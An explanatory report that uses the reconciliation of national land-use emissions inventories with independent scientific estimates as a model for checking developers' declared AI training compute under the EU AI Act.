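# Checking declared AI training compute against independent estimates: the precedent of national land-use emissions

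## Two self-reported totals and the ways to check them

Countries in the Paris Agreement compile their own accounts of the greenhouse gases they release and absorb. In the European Union, companies that train the largest AI models must similarly tell the regulator how much computation a model took. Outsiders can estimate both quantities. Scientists estimate emissions from forests and farmland using satellite images and computer models, and analysts estimate the size of a training run from the number of chips, the time they ran or the electricity they drew.

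Independent estimates of land-use emissions differ widely from the official ones, and climate scientists have been publishing explanations for the gap since at least 2018. Nobody seems to have completed the same check for AI training compute. Applying the land-use procedure to compute is therefore an argument by analogy, in which some steps rest on published sources and others on inference.

### Carbon moving in and out of land

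The IPCC's *Glossary* (2019) defines a flux as the rate at which a gas or liquid flows across a given area. Plants take carbon dioxide out of the air by photosynthesis and store the carbon in wood, roots and soil. Respiration, decay and fire return it to the air. *Low latency global carbon budget reveals strong land sink recovery in 2025* (2026) defines the net land flux as the sum of photosynthesis, respiration, fire and emissions from changes in land use, excluding fossil fuels.

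A forest is a sink in any period when it takes up more carbon than it gives off, and a source when it gives off more. By convention, a sink carries a minus sign. After loggers clear a hectare, the debris rots and the land emits carbon for years, but once young trees take hold, it absorbs carbon for decades. Burned land also emits carbon first and absorbs it later as it regrows. *Differences in anthropogenic greenhouse gas emissions estimates explained* (Lamb, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 8.8 billion tonnes of CO2 from fires in the twelve months from March 2023. If the pattern of burning were stable, regrowth would take up roughly that much over the following decades, but fires are becoming larger and more severe as the climate changes, and the land that recovers from them stores less carbon than before.

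Deciding how much of this people have caused is harder than measuring it, because a measurement of a tree trunk combines three influences that Lamb and colleagues separate. Direct effects come from what people do on the land, such as clearing, planting and harvesting. Indirect effects come from human changes to the wider environment, such as extra CO2 in the air, which speeds up growth. Natural effects include ordinary swings in the weather, pests and lightning fires.

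Melo, Rossi and colleagues say in *The LULUCF Data Hub* that this is why countries use a simpler rule. (LULUCF stands for land use, land-use change and forestry, the heading under which countries report these fluxes.) Countries treat everything that happens on their managed land as human-caused. Managed land is land where people have intervened for production, ecological or social purposes. The modellers behind the Global Carbon Budget, a yearly scientific assessment, count only the direct effects as emissions from land use.

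Together, national inventories for 2001–2023 show land absorbing a net 3.4 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, while the global models show it releasing a net 4.7 billion. Melo and colleagues found that most of this gap of about 8 billion tonnes disappears once both use the same definitions.

Two international bodies divide the work of emissions reporting. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), best known for its assessments of climate science, also has a task force to develop what it describes as an internationally agreed method and software for calculating national emissions and removals. Countries report under a treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), and submit their reports to its secretariat. The parties to the treaty, rather than the IPCC, decide what countries must report. The IPCC's *Frequently Asked Questions* therefore refer readers to the parties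 on whether reporting stops at six gases.

The main document is now the biennial transparency report, which includes the national inventory. According to the UNFCCC's *Biennial Transparency Reports*, countries had to submit their first one by the end of 2024. The poorest countries and small island states may submit at their discretion.

### Computation in a training run

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. In a training run, computers repeatedly feed the model data, compare its output with a target and adjust the parameters slightly. For the largest models, this takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months.

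Training compute is the amount of arithmetic in that process. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP/s would need about 317 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand such chips would take a little under twelve days if they never had to wait for data. In practice chips do spend time waiting, and the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves on a job is called its utilisation.

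Legislators would presumably prefer to regulate models by how dangerous they are, but nobody can measure that before testing a model. Compute is easier to regulate. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists three properties that the literature gives for it: it is detectable, because training needs large facilities and a great deal of power; excludable, because governments can restrict access to advanced chips; and quantifiable, because the number of operations can serve as a rough measure of capability. The EU's AI Act uses compute as such a measure. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models, and it imposes extra duties on that basis.

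The presumption is only a way to sort models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) lists "initial filter" among the functions of such a threshold, and *Beyond Training* (2026) calls it a useful pre-screen at the training stage. *Beyond Training* also reports four techniques by which a developer can obtain a frontier model while staying under the threshold, including reusing parts of existing models and spending more computation when the model answers questions. Those models would fall below the threshold even if the compute figure were perfectly accurate.

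For now, the accuracy of the figures depends on the developers. In the EU, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or being expected to meet it, and supplies its own compute estimate and the method behind it. Ansari looked at the EU, a US executive order revoked in January 2025, and the UK's voluntary arrangements, and found that none had set up an independent technical way to verify that reported compute is accurate or that developers have disclosed the relevant runs. AI therefore usually has one figure and no official estimate to compare it with, whereas land use has two official-looking totals that contradict each other.

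### Four reasons for a gap

Suppose somebody does produce a second figure. Take an invented case in which a developer declares 6 × 10^24 FLOP for a new model. An outside analyst has learned that the developer ran 10,000 chips for 35 days, about 3 million seconds, and that each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s. The analyst assumes 40% utilisation and multiplies:

10,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 3,000,000 s × 0.4 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

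This is twice the declared figure, and the European threshold lies between the two. At least four stories fit these numbers exactly:

- The two sides counted different things. Half of the 35 days went on trial runs, which the analyst included and the developer left out.
- The developer made a mistake. The chips stood in two halls, and whoever compiled the figure added up the logs from only one.
- The analyst made a mistake. The chips spent much of their time waiting for data, and real utilisation was 20%.
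- The developer knew that the total was 1.2 × 10^25 and declared half of it to stay under the threshold.

The difference between the two figures is the same whichever explanation is true. The explanations can also both be true, so a match proves less than it seems to. If the developer had hidden half the run and the analyst had assumed 20% utilisation when it was really 40%, the two figures would agree and both would be wrong.

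Other kinds of evidence can distinguish these explanations. Asking each side what it counted can reveal a difference in definitions without any new measurement. A second analyst using a different method may find an error in the estimate, and someone who rechecks the logs may find an error in the declaration. Concealment is the hardest to establish because it differs from an honest mistake only in what the developer knew.

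In the climate literature, Lamb and colleagues distinguish differences in data and methods, which can reflect real uncertainty, from differences in where each group draws the boundary of what it counts. Boundary differences can arise without anyone being wrong. The IPCC (2024) report of an expert meeting on the land-use gap compares the groups to speakers of different languages, and it advises against presenting the gap as science versus inventories, because inventories are science too.

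Honest errors occur on both sides as well. The IPCC answers give the example of a compiler who models a forest with values measured under a different climate. The result will be biased even if every measurement was careful. On the modellers' side, Lamb and colleagues note that vegetation models represent the location and trend of fires poorly, which leaves CO2 out of estimates of the global land sink.

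Concealment gets more attention in the AI literature. *Position* (2026) describes self-reporting bias, in which developers disclose favourable measurements and omit unfavourable ones, and warns that cryptographic signatures solve only part of the problem. A signature can show that nobody has altered a figure since the developer signed it, but not that the figure was true.

Misreading a gap does harm whether the analyst is too suspicious or too trusting. Lamb and colleagues worry that observers will lose trust in official inventories just because the inventories seem to leave things out. An analyst who accused a developer of cheating because of a twofold gap could do similar damage, and might only have the utilisation wrong. But a developer that had hidden half a run could blame definitions, and nobody could contradict it until the definitions were agreed and the total recalculated. This seems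 the best argument for settling definitions before discussing motives.

An independent estimate may share data with the total it is meant to check. Lamb and colleagues point out that many emissions datasets draw on the same underlying statistics, and that some include others in full. When two such datasets agree, it is partly because they share data, so their agreement is weaker evidence that either is correct. Similarly, an estimate of training compute that starts from the developer's published parameter count is only partly independent of the developer.

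### Accuracy and completeness

All four cases involve a model that the developer declared. A developer could also report one model's compute exactly and leave another model undeclared.

The IPCC glossary distinguishes accuracy from completeness. An estimate is accurate if it is neither systematically too high nor systematically too low, as far as anyone can judge. An inventory is complete if it covers all the sources, sinks and gases in the guidelines for the whole territory, along with any others specific to the country. Completeness therefore depends on what the rules require. A country's inventory can be complete without its unmanaged forest, because countries are not required to report it. Likewise, a developer's declaration can be complete without runs that are too small to report.

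*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verification of AI rules in much the same way. One part is checking declared uses of computing power, including whether a model was made the way its developer claims. The other is checking that there are no undeclared uses, which requires accounting for what known data centres do and establishing that nobody has a hidden one. A tool can do the first well without helping with the second. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a group of AI machines, as raw evidence for checking declared work, but places undeclared computing resources outside its scope.

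Missing reports are easier to spot for land use than for compute because the full list of countries is known. The UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025) could state that the more than 100 first reports received by mid-April 2025 represented about 75% of global emissions in 2020, and Melo and colleagues could count 12 countries that have never supplied land-use data. Satellites observe those countries even though they don't report. An outside estimate of a training run, by contrast, normally starts with a known model. It can test the accuracy of that model's declared figure, but an undeclared model gives the analyst nothing to start from. Checking that all training runs had been declared would require searching for chips and data centres, then establishing what they were used for.

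### The five steps

The land-use check can be divided into five consecutive steps, though this division is one interpretation of how the climate field works. The third and fourth steps have no published counterpart for declared training compute.

1. Declare. A country submits its inventory, compiled by agreed methods. A developer states its FLOP total and how it arrived at it.
2. Estimate independently. Someone outside produces a figure for the same country or the same model, as far as possible from other data.
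3. Translate. Analysts re-sort and adjust the independent estimate until it covers the same things as the declaration. Participants in the IPCC's 2024 meeting preferred this word to "reconcile" or "harmonize". They also preferred to adjust the models' results and leave the inventories alone, because compilers work from observations that cannot separate direct from indirect effects.
4. Explain the residual, the difference that remains after translation. With definitions out of the way, the candidates are error on either side and concealment, along with any flaw in the translation itself.
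5. Review. Outside experts examine the declaration and the methods behind it. For climate reports, the UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* provide for a technical expert review and then for a "facilitative, multilateral consideration" of each country's progress. The next round of reports is due by 31 December 2026.

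## How countries compile and report land-use emissions

A country's declared land-use total is itself an estimate, because no one can meter a forest's emissions directly. A compiler, usually in an environment ministry or a forest agency, multiplies areas of land by rates of carbon gain and loss and adds up the results. The IPCC notes that parties to the UNFCCC have agreed to use its guidelines for this. The current edition dates from 2006, and a refinement from the IPCC (2019) updates and supplements it without replacing it.

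*Introduction* (Paustian, Ravindranath and colleagues, 2006), the opening chapter of the guidelines' land volume, sets out eleven steps for compiling a country's land-use emissions. The compiler starts by dividing the country into managed and unmanaged land and ends by deciding what to improve next time. The early steps require most of the judgement.

### Land, data and tiers

The compiler sorts the land into six categories: forest land, cropland, grassland, wetlands, settlements and other land. They then have to subdivide each category by climate, soil or ecological region, because a hectare of boreal spruce and a hectare of rainforest gain carbon at very different rates. They also separate land that was already in a category from land converted from another. By default, land counts as converted for 20 years, the time the guidelines assume carbon stocks need to settle after a change of use.

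Countries report the carbon gained or lost when land is converted under the land's new use. If a farmer clears forest to grow soy, the loss appears under cropland, so anyone who wants a country's deforestation emissions has to collect them from the five categories other than forest. Melo and colleagues found the reported figures too coarse for this in 14 countries. For those countries, they counted a category's total as deforestation if it was a net emission and as other land use if it was a net removal.

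The compiler then needs two kinds of numbers. Activity data measure quantities such as hectares of forest or cubic metres of timber cut. Emission and removal factors give the carbon released or absorbed per unit, such as the tonnes a hectare of young pine takes up in a year. The five carbon pools are living biomass above ground, roots, dead wood, litter and soil. Compilers report harvested wood separately because a roof beam can hold carbon for a century.

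For the factors, the guidelines offer three tiers of method:

- **Tier 1** uses equations and default factors from the guidelines. Even the areas can come from global statistics.
- **Tier 2** can keep the same equations but uses factors specific to the country or region for the most important categories.
- **Tier 3** uses repeated field sampling, models or both, with detailed data from below the national level.

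Higher tiers are generally more accurate and cost more. Paustian and colleagues therefore direct countries' effort to "key categories", the ones that most affect a country's total, its trend or its uncertainty. A country can mix tiers, for example by using tier 2 for its trees and tier 1 for its soils.

Tier 1 takes little effort partly because it assumes that some carbon stocks do not change. *Generic Methodologies Applicable to Multiple Land-Use Categories* (Aalde, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2006) lists the simplifications. Tier 1 treats root carbon as constant and assumes that dead wood and litter in a standing forest gain as much carbon as they lose. After a fire or storm, it counts all the carbon that the dead trees will release over the following years as an emission in the year of the event. Two compilers could both follow the guidelines for the same forest and get different answers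 because one worked at tier 1 and the other at tier 3.

### Two formulas and one forest

Aalde and colleagues give two methods for calculating the yearly change in a carbon stock, and consider them equally valid. The gain-loss method subtracts the year's losses (ΔC_L) from its gains (ΔC_G):

ΔC = ΔC_G − ΔC_L

The stock-difference method takes the carbon found in two surveys, C_t1 and C_t2, and divides the difference by the years between them:

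ΔC = (C_t2 − C_t1) / (t2 − t1)

Take an invented country with 100,000 hectares of managed forest. Each hectare adds 4 tonnes of dry plant matter above ground every year, the roots add a quarter as much again, and half of dry matter is carbon. The yearly gain is:

100,000 × 4 × 1.25 × 0.5 = 250,000 tonnes of carbon

Loggers remove 120,000 tonnes of carbon a year, households take 20,000 as firewood, and fire and insects account for another 10,000. That makes 150,000 tonnes of losses and a net gain of 100,000. To turn this into CO2, the compiler multiplies by 44/12, the ratio of the molecular weight of CO2 to that of carbon, and reverses the sign, because carbon that the forest gains is carbon that the air loses:

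100,000 × (−44/12) ≈ −367,000 tonnes of CO2 a year

A second compiler has two field surveys of the same forest, ten years apart. The first found 200 cubic metres of usable trunk wood per hectare. A conversion factor of 0.8 tonnes per cubic metre turns this into the dry weight of the whole tree above ground, and the allowances for roots and carbon content are the same as before:

200 × 0.8 × 1.25 × 0.5 = 100 tonnes of carbon per hectare

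Over the whole forest that is 10 million tonnes. The second survey found 220 cubic metres per hectare, which converts to 11 million tonnes. The difference, divided by ten years, is again 100,000 tonnes of carbon a year.

The two methods agree here only because the numbers were chosen that way. With real data, they are prone to different errors. If the first compiler's growth rate is 10% too high, the gain becomes 275,000 tonnes and the net figure 125,000, which is 25% too high. If the second survey overstates the carbon by 1%, the sink comes out 11% too large. The errors grow in both cases because the net figure is a small difference between large numbers. A country's choice of method depends mostly on the data it has, since the stock-difference method needs repeated surveys, which many countries don't run.

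Inventories state uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. Melo and colleagues, working from incomplete information, put this uncertainty at about 35% of the net land-use flux for developed countries and about 50% for developing ones. For the invented forest, 35% would mean a sink of between 238,000 and 495,000 tonnes of CO2. The intervals are mainly useful for showing compilers where better data would help most. They are less useful for comparing an inventory with an outside estimate. Melo and colleagues don't use them that way because each group calculates its uncertainty differently and the intervals may not include biases. Percentages are also uninformative when gains and losses nearly cancel, because even a small error is then large relative to the net figure.

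### Why everything on managed land counts

A practical reason for the managed land rule is that field surveys show how much trees have grown but not how much of that growth is due to people, and taking more measurements doesn't separate the two.

Paustian and colleagues also defend the rule on its merits. Direct human effects occur only on managed land, by definition, and many indirect effects, such as nitrogen pollution and accidental fires, are concentrated where people are active. Natural variations tend to average out over time and across a large area, which leaves human activity as the main influence on the total.

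The second reason is weaker for CO2, which also fertilises forests that nobody visits, and the chapter acknowledges that no part of the Earth's surface is entirely free of human influence. The third depends on a fairly stable pattern of fires, pests and storms, and fires are getting larger. So the rule is best understood as a workable convention, which gives a total that countries can compile from data they have but doesn't directly measure human influence.

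Each country also decides which of its land counts as managed. Melo and colleagues give the managed share of forest as 99% in the European Union, 97% in the United States, 82% in Russia, 62% in Canada and about half in Brazil. These shares don't simply reflect how heavily people use the forest, since Brazil's managed half includes protected indigenous lands in the Amazon. Only nine countries report a managed forest area that differs from their total forest area. Another 41 or so, including all EU members, China, India and Indonesia, treat all their forest as managed, either explicitly or by implication. Most developing countries don't distinguish managed from unmanaged forest, as Grassi, Conchedda and colleagues also found in *Carbon fluxes from land 2000–2020* (2022).

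A country that extended its managed-land boundary around a growing forest would add that forest's uptake to its inventory without planting any trees, though it would also have to count emissions from fires there. To limit this, the guidelines recommend that countries describe their definitions openly, apply them consistently over time and track the unmanaged area too. They don't prescribe where to draw the boundary, and its position accounts for part of the global gap between inventories and models.

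A country may not count a forest's uptake even if the forest is inside the boundary. Some countries treat all their forest as managed but include tree growth only in plantations, or only in secondary or protected forest, often because they have no reliable growth data for the rest. *Harmonising the land-use flux estimates of global models and national inventories* (Grassi, Schwingshackl and colleagues, 2023) describes similar gaps in which carbon pools countries report. Developing countries typically report living biomass, but many leave out dead wood and mineral soils, and only a few report emissions from organic soils such as peat.

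### Wildfires in Canada and Australia

Taken literally, the managed land rule counts emissions from a lightning fire in a managed forest as human emissions. A bad fire year can then hide the effect of forest management on emissions, and countries with large fires have looked for ways to avoid this.

Canada estimates emissions from severe natural disturbances on managed land, including wildfires and pest outbreaks, but lists them separately in its inventory. Natural Resources Canada explains that the separation is meant to clarify trends and account for yearly variability. According to a Government of Canada leaflet (2024), the wildfire estimate covers emissions from the fire itself, emissions that continue for years afterwards, and the carbon that the regrowing stand absorbs. Once the new trees reach commercial maturity, the inventory again counts the stand, including its carbon uptake, under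 human activity.

Nature Canada, a conservation group, considers Canada's accounting for wildfires biased. By its figures, Canada excluded 1,100 million tonnes of wildfire emissions from its 2023 total but counted 120 million tonnes of uptake by forests that had regrown naturally after earlier fires. The inventory reported net emissions of 18 million tonnes from forest land and wood products for that year. Without the uptake from regrowth, the figure would be 138 million tonnes.

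The objection has some force, because it doesn't depend on blaming Canada for the fires. It rests only on the principle that emissions from a fire and removals from the regrowth that follows should both be counted in the main total or both be left out. But including 1,100 million tonnes of wildfire emissions would have made the 2023 total useless for judging forest management that year. An outside analyst needs to know that the fires are excluded in any case, because a satellite-based estimate of Canada's managed forest would include them unless someone took them out.

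Australia also separates fires beyond human control from other fires, but its inventory averages the carbon loss and later recovery over time because it expects the forest to grow back. Even a season like 2019–20 therefore has little effect on the reported trend. This approach applies the guidelines' argument about natural variation to individual fires. It would understate emissions if the burned forests did not recover fully.

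### Filing under the Paris Agreement

Until recently, developed countries filed standardised tables every year, while developing countries reported less regularly and without a standard format. To find the developing countries' land-use figures, Grassi and colleagues had to search four kinds of document, some written to obtain payments for protecting forests and others mainly to set out future climate pledges.

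The biennial transparency report brings both groups into one system. Its inventory part consists of a document explaining the methods and a set of common reporting tables, and a further part tracks progress towards the country's pledge. The tables are the most useful addition for outside checkers, because each line means the same thing for every country. Developed countries still file an inventory every year, but even theirs are not very current. The Government of Canada's *Executive summary of the report* (2026) gives a lag of fifteen and a half months, so the inventory submitted in April 2026 ends with 2024.

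The poorest countries and small island states are allowed discretion, and other developing countries can claim flexibility where they lack capacity. The reporting rules, which the parties adopted in 2018, normally require a yearly series starting in 1990. A developing country that claims flexibility can instead report the reference year of its climate pledge and every year from 2020. It can also cover fewer gases and discuss uncertainty in words where it cannot quantify it.

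*Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC* (Pingault and Martius, 2025) found that 105 parties had submitted a report by 27 February 2025, two months after the first deadline. The 90 that had not were all developing countries. Fewer reports were in a form that analysts could readily use. By April, Melo and colleagues had common tables from 78 countries, 35 of them developing, and used older submissions for another 107.

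The second round started slowly. On 20 May 2026, the UNFCCC listed inventory documents or tables from 38 parties, counting the European Union as one. Nearly all of them were industrialised countries that would have filed a yearly inventory anyway. Brazil, China, India and Indonesia had submitted nothing, with seven months left. The United States, whose withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect in January 2026, was not on the list.

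### Gaps and revisions

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre assemble the global inventory total of −3.4 billion tonnes of CO2 a year from national reports and fill in the missing years. In the current compilation, they filled in 39% of the yearly values for individual countries, down from 48% in the 2022 and 2023 versions. For gaps between two reported years, they draw a straight line between the reported values. Before the first reported year and after the last, they extend the series from the nearest value.

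Most of the gap-filling is for countries with small fluxes. Grassi and colleagues calculated that filled values made up 48% of all values in the 2022 version, but 30% of the total when weighted by size. The main exception is China, which has one of the largest reported sinks in the world but data for only 2005, 2020 and 2021. This pattern seems to reflect the flexibility rule, since 2005 is the base year for China's pledge to cut emissions relative to the size of its economy. The Chinese series between 2005 and 2020 is a straight line, so an independent estimate that showed a dip in 2012 would differ from an interpolated value rather than from one China reported.

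Grassi and colleagues also left out any reported national forest sink above 30 tonnes of CO2 per hectare a year over more than a million hectares, because they considered it biophysically impossible. (The invented forest above absorbs 3.7 tonnes per hectare.) The choice of which report to use can matter even more. For 2000–2020, their compilation of country reports gave a global sink of 1.6 billion tonnes a year. The UNFCCC's online database, which also holds countries' own reports, gave 5.4 billion when gaps were filled by the same method, mostly because its entries for developing countries were older and less comprehensive. The total that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) calculates from what countries report about their forests was a net source of 1.1 billion.

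Revisions have changed the total by about as much. When a compiler adopts a new method or better data, the IPCC advises recalculating every earlier year the same way if possible. Otherwise the series would jump in the year the method changed, and readers could mistake that for a real change in the forest. Following this advice therefore changes the published figures for past years. In 2018, the compiled inventories showed land as a net source of 0.1 billion tonnes of CO2 a year for 2005–2015. The 2024 compilation shows a net sink of 3.3 billion tonnes a year for the same period.

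Developing countries account for 2.2 billion of that 3.4 billion shift. Melo and colleagues attribute this portion to more countries reporting, and reporting more fully. The number of developing countries that had submitted at least one biennial update report, the predecessor of the transparency report, rose from 40 in 2018 to 113 by the 2024 compilation. Updating the data for one country, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, raised the global sink for 2000–2020 from 1.6 to 1.9 billion tonnes between the 2022 and 2023 versions. The country had begun reporting a time series for its forest sink. Among developed countries, the largest recent change came from Russia, where new forest survey data substantially increased the reported sink.

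These revisions have mostly lowered countries' reported net emissions. Fuller reporting would be expected to do this even if every compiler was honest, because forest uptake is hard to measure and was often the missing part. The revisions also make it harder to compare declared figures with independent estimates. An unchanged model estimate that exactly matched the 2018 total would, by 2024, have differed from the declared total by 3.4 billion tonnes.

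### Satellite data and self-checks

Satellites could fill some of these gaps, but most countries don't report using them. Bonì and Taramelli (2026), in *Earth observation for land representation*, reviewed the land-use submissions, including the first transparency reports, and found that only 75 of 195 parties explicitly mentioned satellite or other Earth observation data. Ready-made global products, such as worldwide land cover maps, appeared in 14% of the submissions. The true share of users may be somewhat higher, since a compiler can use a satellite map without saying so.

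Bonì and Taramelli blame low uptake more on the satellite products than on the compilers, finding the products inadequate and hard to use for compiling inventories. One problem is that satellites detect land cover, while countries report land use under the guidelines. A clear-cut that the owner is about to replant looks like bare ground from orbit but remains forest land in the inventory. IUSS Pavia's *New ISPRA–IUSS study in Journal Climate Policy* (2026) lists remedies including designing products together with inventory compilers and documenting the products' uncertainty better. Low uptake does leave satellite-based estimates more independent of the inventories, which is an advantage when using them as a check.

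Under the guidelines, countries should also check their own inventories. Quality control starts with the first of the eleven steps, and Paustian and colleagues want tier 3 models to go through checks, audits and validation. The guidelines' general volume uses the word "verification" only for comparisons with data from outside the inventory. A compiler can recalculate a category with a different tier, or compare its estimate with another body's figures or with measurements of gases in the atmosphere. The 2019 refinement gives fuller guidance on atmospheric comparisons.

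A comparison with FAO figures is easy to make but a weak test, because the same government supplied much of the underlying information. The country also chooses and carries out the comparison itself. If the two figures disagree, the compiler is supposed to look for the cause, but the guidelines set no threshold above which the inventory must change.

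## How independent estimates of land-use emissions are made

Scientists have four main ways to make non-government estimates of land-use emissions. Bookkeeping models and vegetation models calculate what happens to carbon on the ground. The Global Forest Watch model multiplies satellite maps of forest by carbon factors. Atmospheric inversions start from CO2 in the air and work back to the land that released or absorbed it.

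Most of the latest figures come from the Global Carbon Budget. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the methods and gives averages for 2015–2024. *Global Carbon Budget 2026*, released as a preprint in November 2026, adds another year. Melo and colleagues give an average for Global Forest Watch for 2001–2023. In the table, a minus sign again means that land absorbs carbon.

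| Method | What the figure covers | Billion tonnes of CO2 a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping models | Direct effects of land use | +5.0 ± 2.6 | Friedlingstein and colleagues |
| Vegetation models | Response of land to CO2, nitrogen and climate | −8.8 ± 2.9 | Friedlingstein and colleagues |
| Global Forest Watch | All carbon gains and losses in forests | −5.8, stated without a range | Melo and colleagues |
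| Atmospheric inversions | All land, whatever the cause | −4.8 ± 1.1 | Friedlingstein and colleagues |

The figures differ mainly because they cover different things, so analysts have to adjust them before comparing them with an inventory. The uncertainty ranges aren't directly comparable either, because the budget reports one standard deviation, which should contain the true value about 68% of the time, while inventories report 95% ranges. At 95%, the bookkeeping range would be roughly twice as wide, from about zero to ten billion tonnes.

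### Bookkeeping models

A bookkeeping model needs a record of how land use has changed, such as the area of forest that farmers cleared for crops each year. It also needs the carbon density of each kind of vegetation and soil, in tonnes per hectare, and response curves that show how fast debris rots, wood products decay and trees grow back. The model applies these curves to every recorded change, then calculates each year's total by adding up the carbon that all past changes are still releasing or absorbing.

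Suppose farmers clear 1,000 hectares of forest holding 150 tonnes of carbon per hectare. They burn half of it straight away, releasing 75,000 tonnes of carbon, or 275,000 tonnes of CO2. The other half rots, losing a tenth of what remains each year. That adds 27,500 tonnes of CO2 in the second year and 24,750 in the third. If the farmers later abandon the land, the model switches to a regrowth curve. At 3 tonnes of carbon per hectare a year, the new forest would absorb 11,000 tonnes of CO2 annually. In these models, regrowth after logging typically stops once the forest regains its previous carbon stock.

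The 2025 budget averages three such models, BLUE, LUCE and OSCAR, and adds emissions from drained and burning peat from other datasets. The three models give net emissions of 4.8 to 5.9 billion tonnes a year. Their estimates of the components differ more. Those for deforestation alone range from 5.5 to 8.4 billion tonnes, partly because the models differ in how they represent shifting cultivation, where farmers clear a plot, use it for a few years and let the forest return. Including more of it raises both emissions and regrowth, which largely cancel in the net figure.

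The stated uncertainty of 2.6 billion tonnes is much wider than the spread between the models. Friedlingstein and colleagues describe it as a "best value judgement" rather than a calculation. The wider range seems reasonable, because three models with similar structures could easily share an error.

The newest estimates have changed little. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives an average of 4.9 billion tonnes a year for 2016–2025, about 21% below the previous decade's average. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* puts emissions from permanent deforestation at around 3.8 billion tonnes a year, with new and replanted forests offsetting about half of that. It projects that net land-use emissions will rise to 5.1 billion tonnes in 2026, mostly because of peat fires and forest degradation in Southeast Asia.

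Changes of method have affected the estimates more than the extra year of data. Until the 2024 edition, the budget also used a model from Houghton and colleagues that gave the lowest emissions estimates of the group. The 2025 edition dropped it, which raised the average. The same edition changed how the three remaining models treat carbon density. Extra CO2 in the air has made many forests denser, so clearing a hectare today releases more carbon than it would have a century ago. All three models now account for this. They still leave out the carbon absorbed by this extra growth, which the budget assigns to the natural land sink.

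Bookkeeping models miss whatever the land-use records miss. They generally leave out fires, storms and insect outbreaks, so they may overstate how much carbon replanted forests take up. They use averages for a country or a vegetation type, so they treat a carefully thinned forest the same as a badly thinned one. They also depend on changes in forest cover, so they can miss large carbon losses in forests that remain standing. In 2024 degradation in the Amazon was unusually high while deforestation was relatively low, and the budget's method did not pick up the degradation. The 2024 estimate could hardly have reflected that year's drought anyway, because the land-use data ended in 2023 and the modellers extended the trend.

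### Vegetation models

Dynamic global vegetation models (DGVMs) simulate photosynthesis, respiration, growth and decay on each patch of the Earth's land. They step through the historical record, using the temperature, rainfall and CO2 of the time. The 2025 budget uses 22 DGVMs. Fifteen of them include nitrogen, which limits how much plants can benefit from extra CO2.

The budget uses these models mainly to estimate the natural land sink, the carbon that land absorbs for reasons other than land use. Modellers feed in the actual changes in CO2, nitrogen and climate but hold land use fixed at its pre-industrial pattern, so any change in carbon must come from the environment. They also do a run in which land use changes as it did historically. The difference between the two runs gives a second estimate of land-use emissions. The budget uses that estimate only to help judge the uncertainty of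 the bookkeeping figure, because vegetation models vary greatly in which farming and forestry practices they include.

A simulation that holds land use fixed still has forest where there are now fields and pasture, and trees respond to extra CO2 more strongly than crops do. Earlier editions of the budget that took the natural sink directly from vegetation models therefore overstated it. The 2025 budget is the first to correct for this, which lowers the sink by 19%, or about 2.2 billion tonnes of CO2 a year. That is nearly half of all net land-use emissions in the bookkeeping models.

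After the correction, the sink averages 8.8 ± 2.9 billion tonnes a year. In further runs that separate its causes, rising CO2 alone produces a sink of 11.7 billion tonnes, and changes in climate reduce that by about a quarter. The sink varies widely from year to year. It fell to about 7 billion tonnes in 2024, when El Niño brought drought to much of the tropics, and *Global Carbon Budget 2026* puts it at 13.2 ± 3.3 billion for 2025.

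Nobody can measure the natural sink directly for the whole planet, so it is hard to reject a bad model. One of the 22 models, ED, gives a sink of 18 billion tonnes, twice the average, because its plants respond very strongly to CO2. Friedlingstein and colleagues call it an outlier but keep it in. Trials that released CO2 over living forest plots give good evidence that the effect exists, with 41% more CO2 leading to about 22% more plant growth. But faster growth doesn't necessarily mean more stored carbon. Between 1985 and 2011 the sink in undisturbed Amazon plots declined as more trees died, and satellite records don't show the rise in living biomass that the models predict.

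The models are also weak on drought and fire. Few of them simulate trees dying of drought, and only eight include some form of forest age structure. Fire emissions in 2024 were 1.6 billion tonnes of CO2 above the ten-year average, according to satellite-based data, but the models reproduced less than half of that excess. Their estimates are therefore more reliable over a decade than for a single year with severe fires.

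### The Global Forest Watch model

Global Forest Watch is a forest-monitoring service run by the World Resources Institute, a research organisation. Its carbon model uses satellite maps that divide the world's forests into squares about 30 metres across. Where the maps show that trees have been lost, the model estimates emissions by multiplying the area by the carbon each hectare held. Where forest remains or has grown back, it multiplies the area by a removal factor, which is the carbon that a hectare of such forest absorbs in a year. The net flux is total emissions minus total removals across all squares.

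Small errors in the maps can greatly change the estimates. A square of 30 by 30 metres covers 0.09 hectares. If the forest holds 150 tonnes of carbon per hectare, clearing the square releases about 50 tonnes of CO2. If standing forest absorbs one tonne of carbon per hectare a year, each square takes up about a third of a tonne of CO2 a year. Clearing one square therefore cancels a year's growth in 150 others, and a map that missed it would make a landscape in balance look like a sink.

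The model's great advantage is that it is detailed enough to produce a figure for a single district. Its forest areas also don't depend on what a government has reported. But it covers only forests, so it misses farm soils and grassland. It also cannot separate human from natural causes, because satellite images show that trees have gone or grown but not why. This is why it gives a larger sink than the inventories, which leave out the unmanaged forest that some countries have. Its removal factors are averages, so if drought slows growth across a region for three years but the trees stay standing, the maps and the estimate hardly change.

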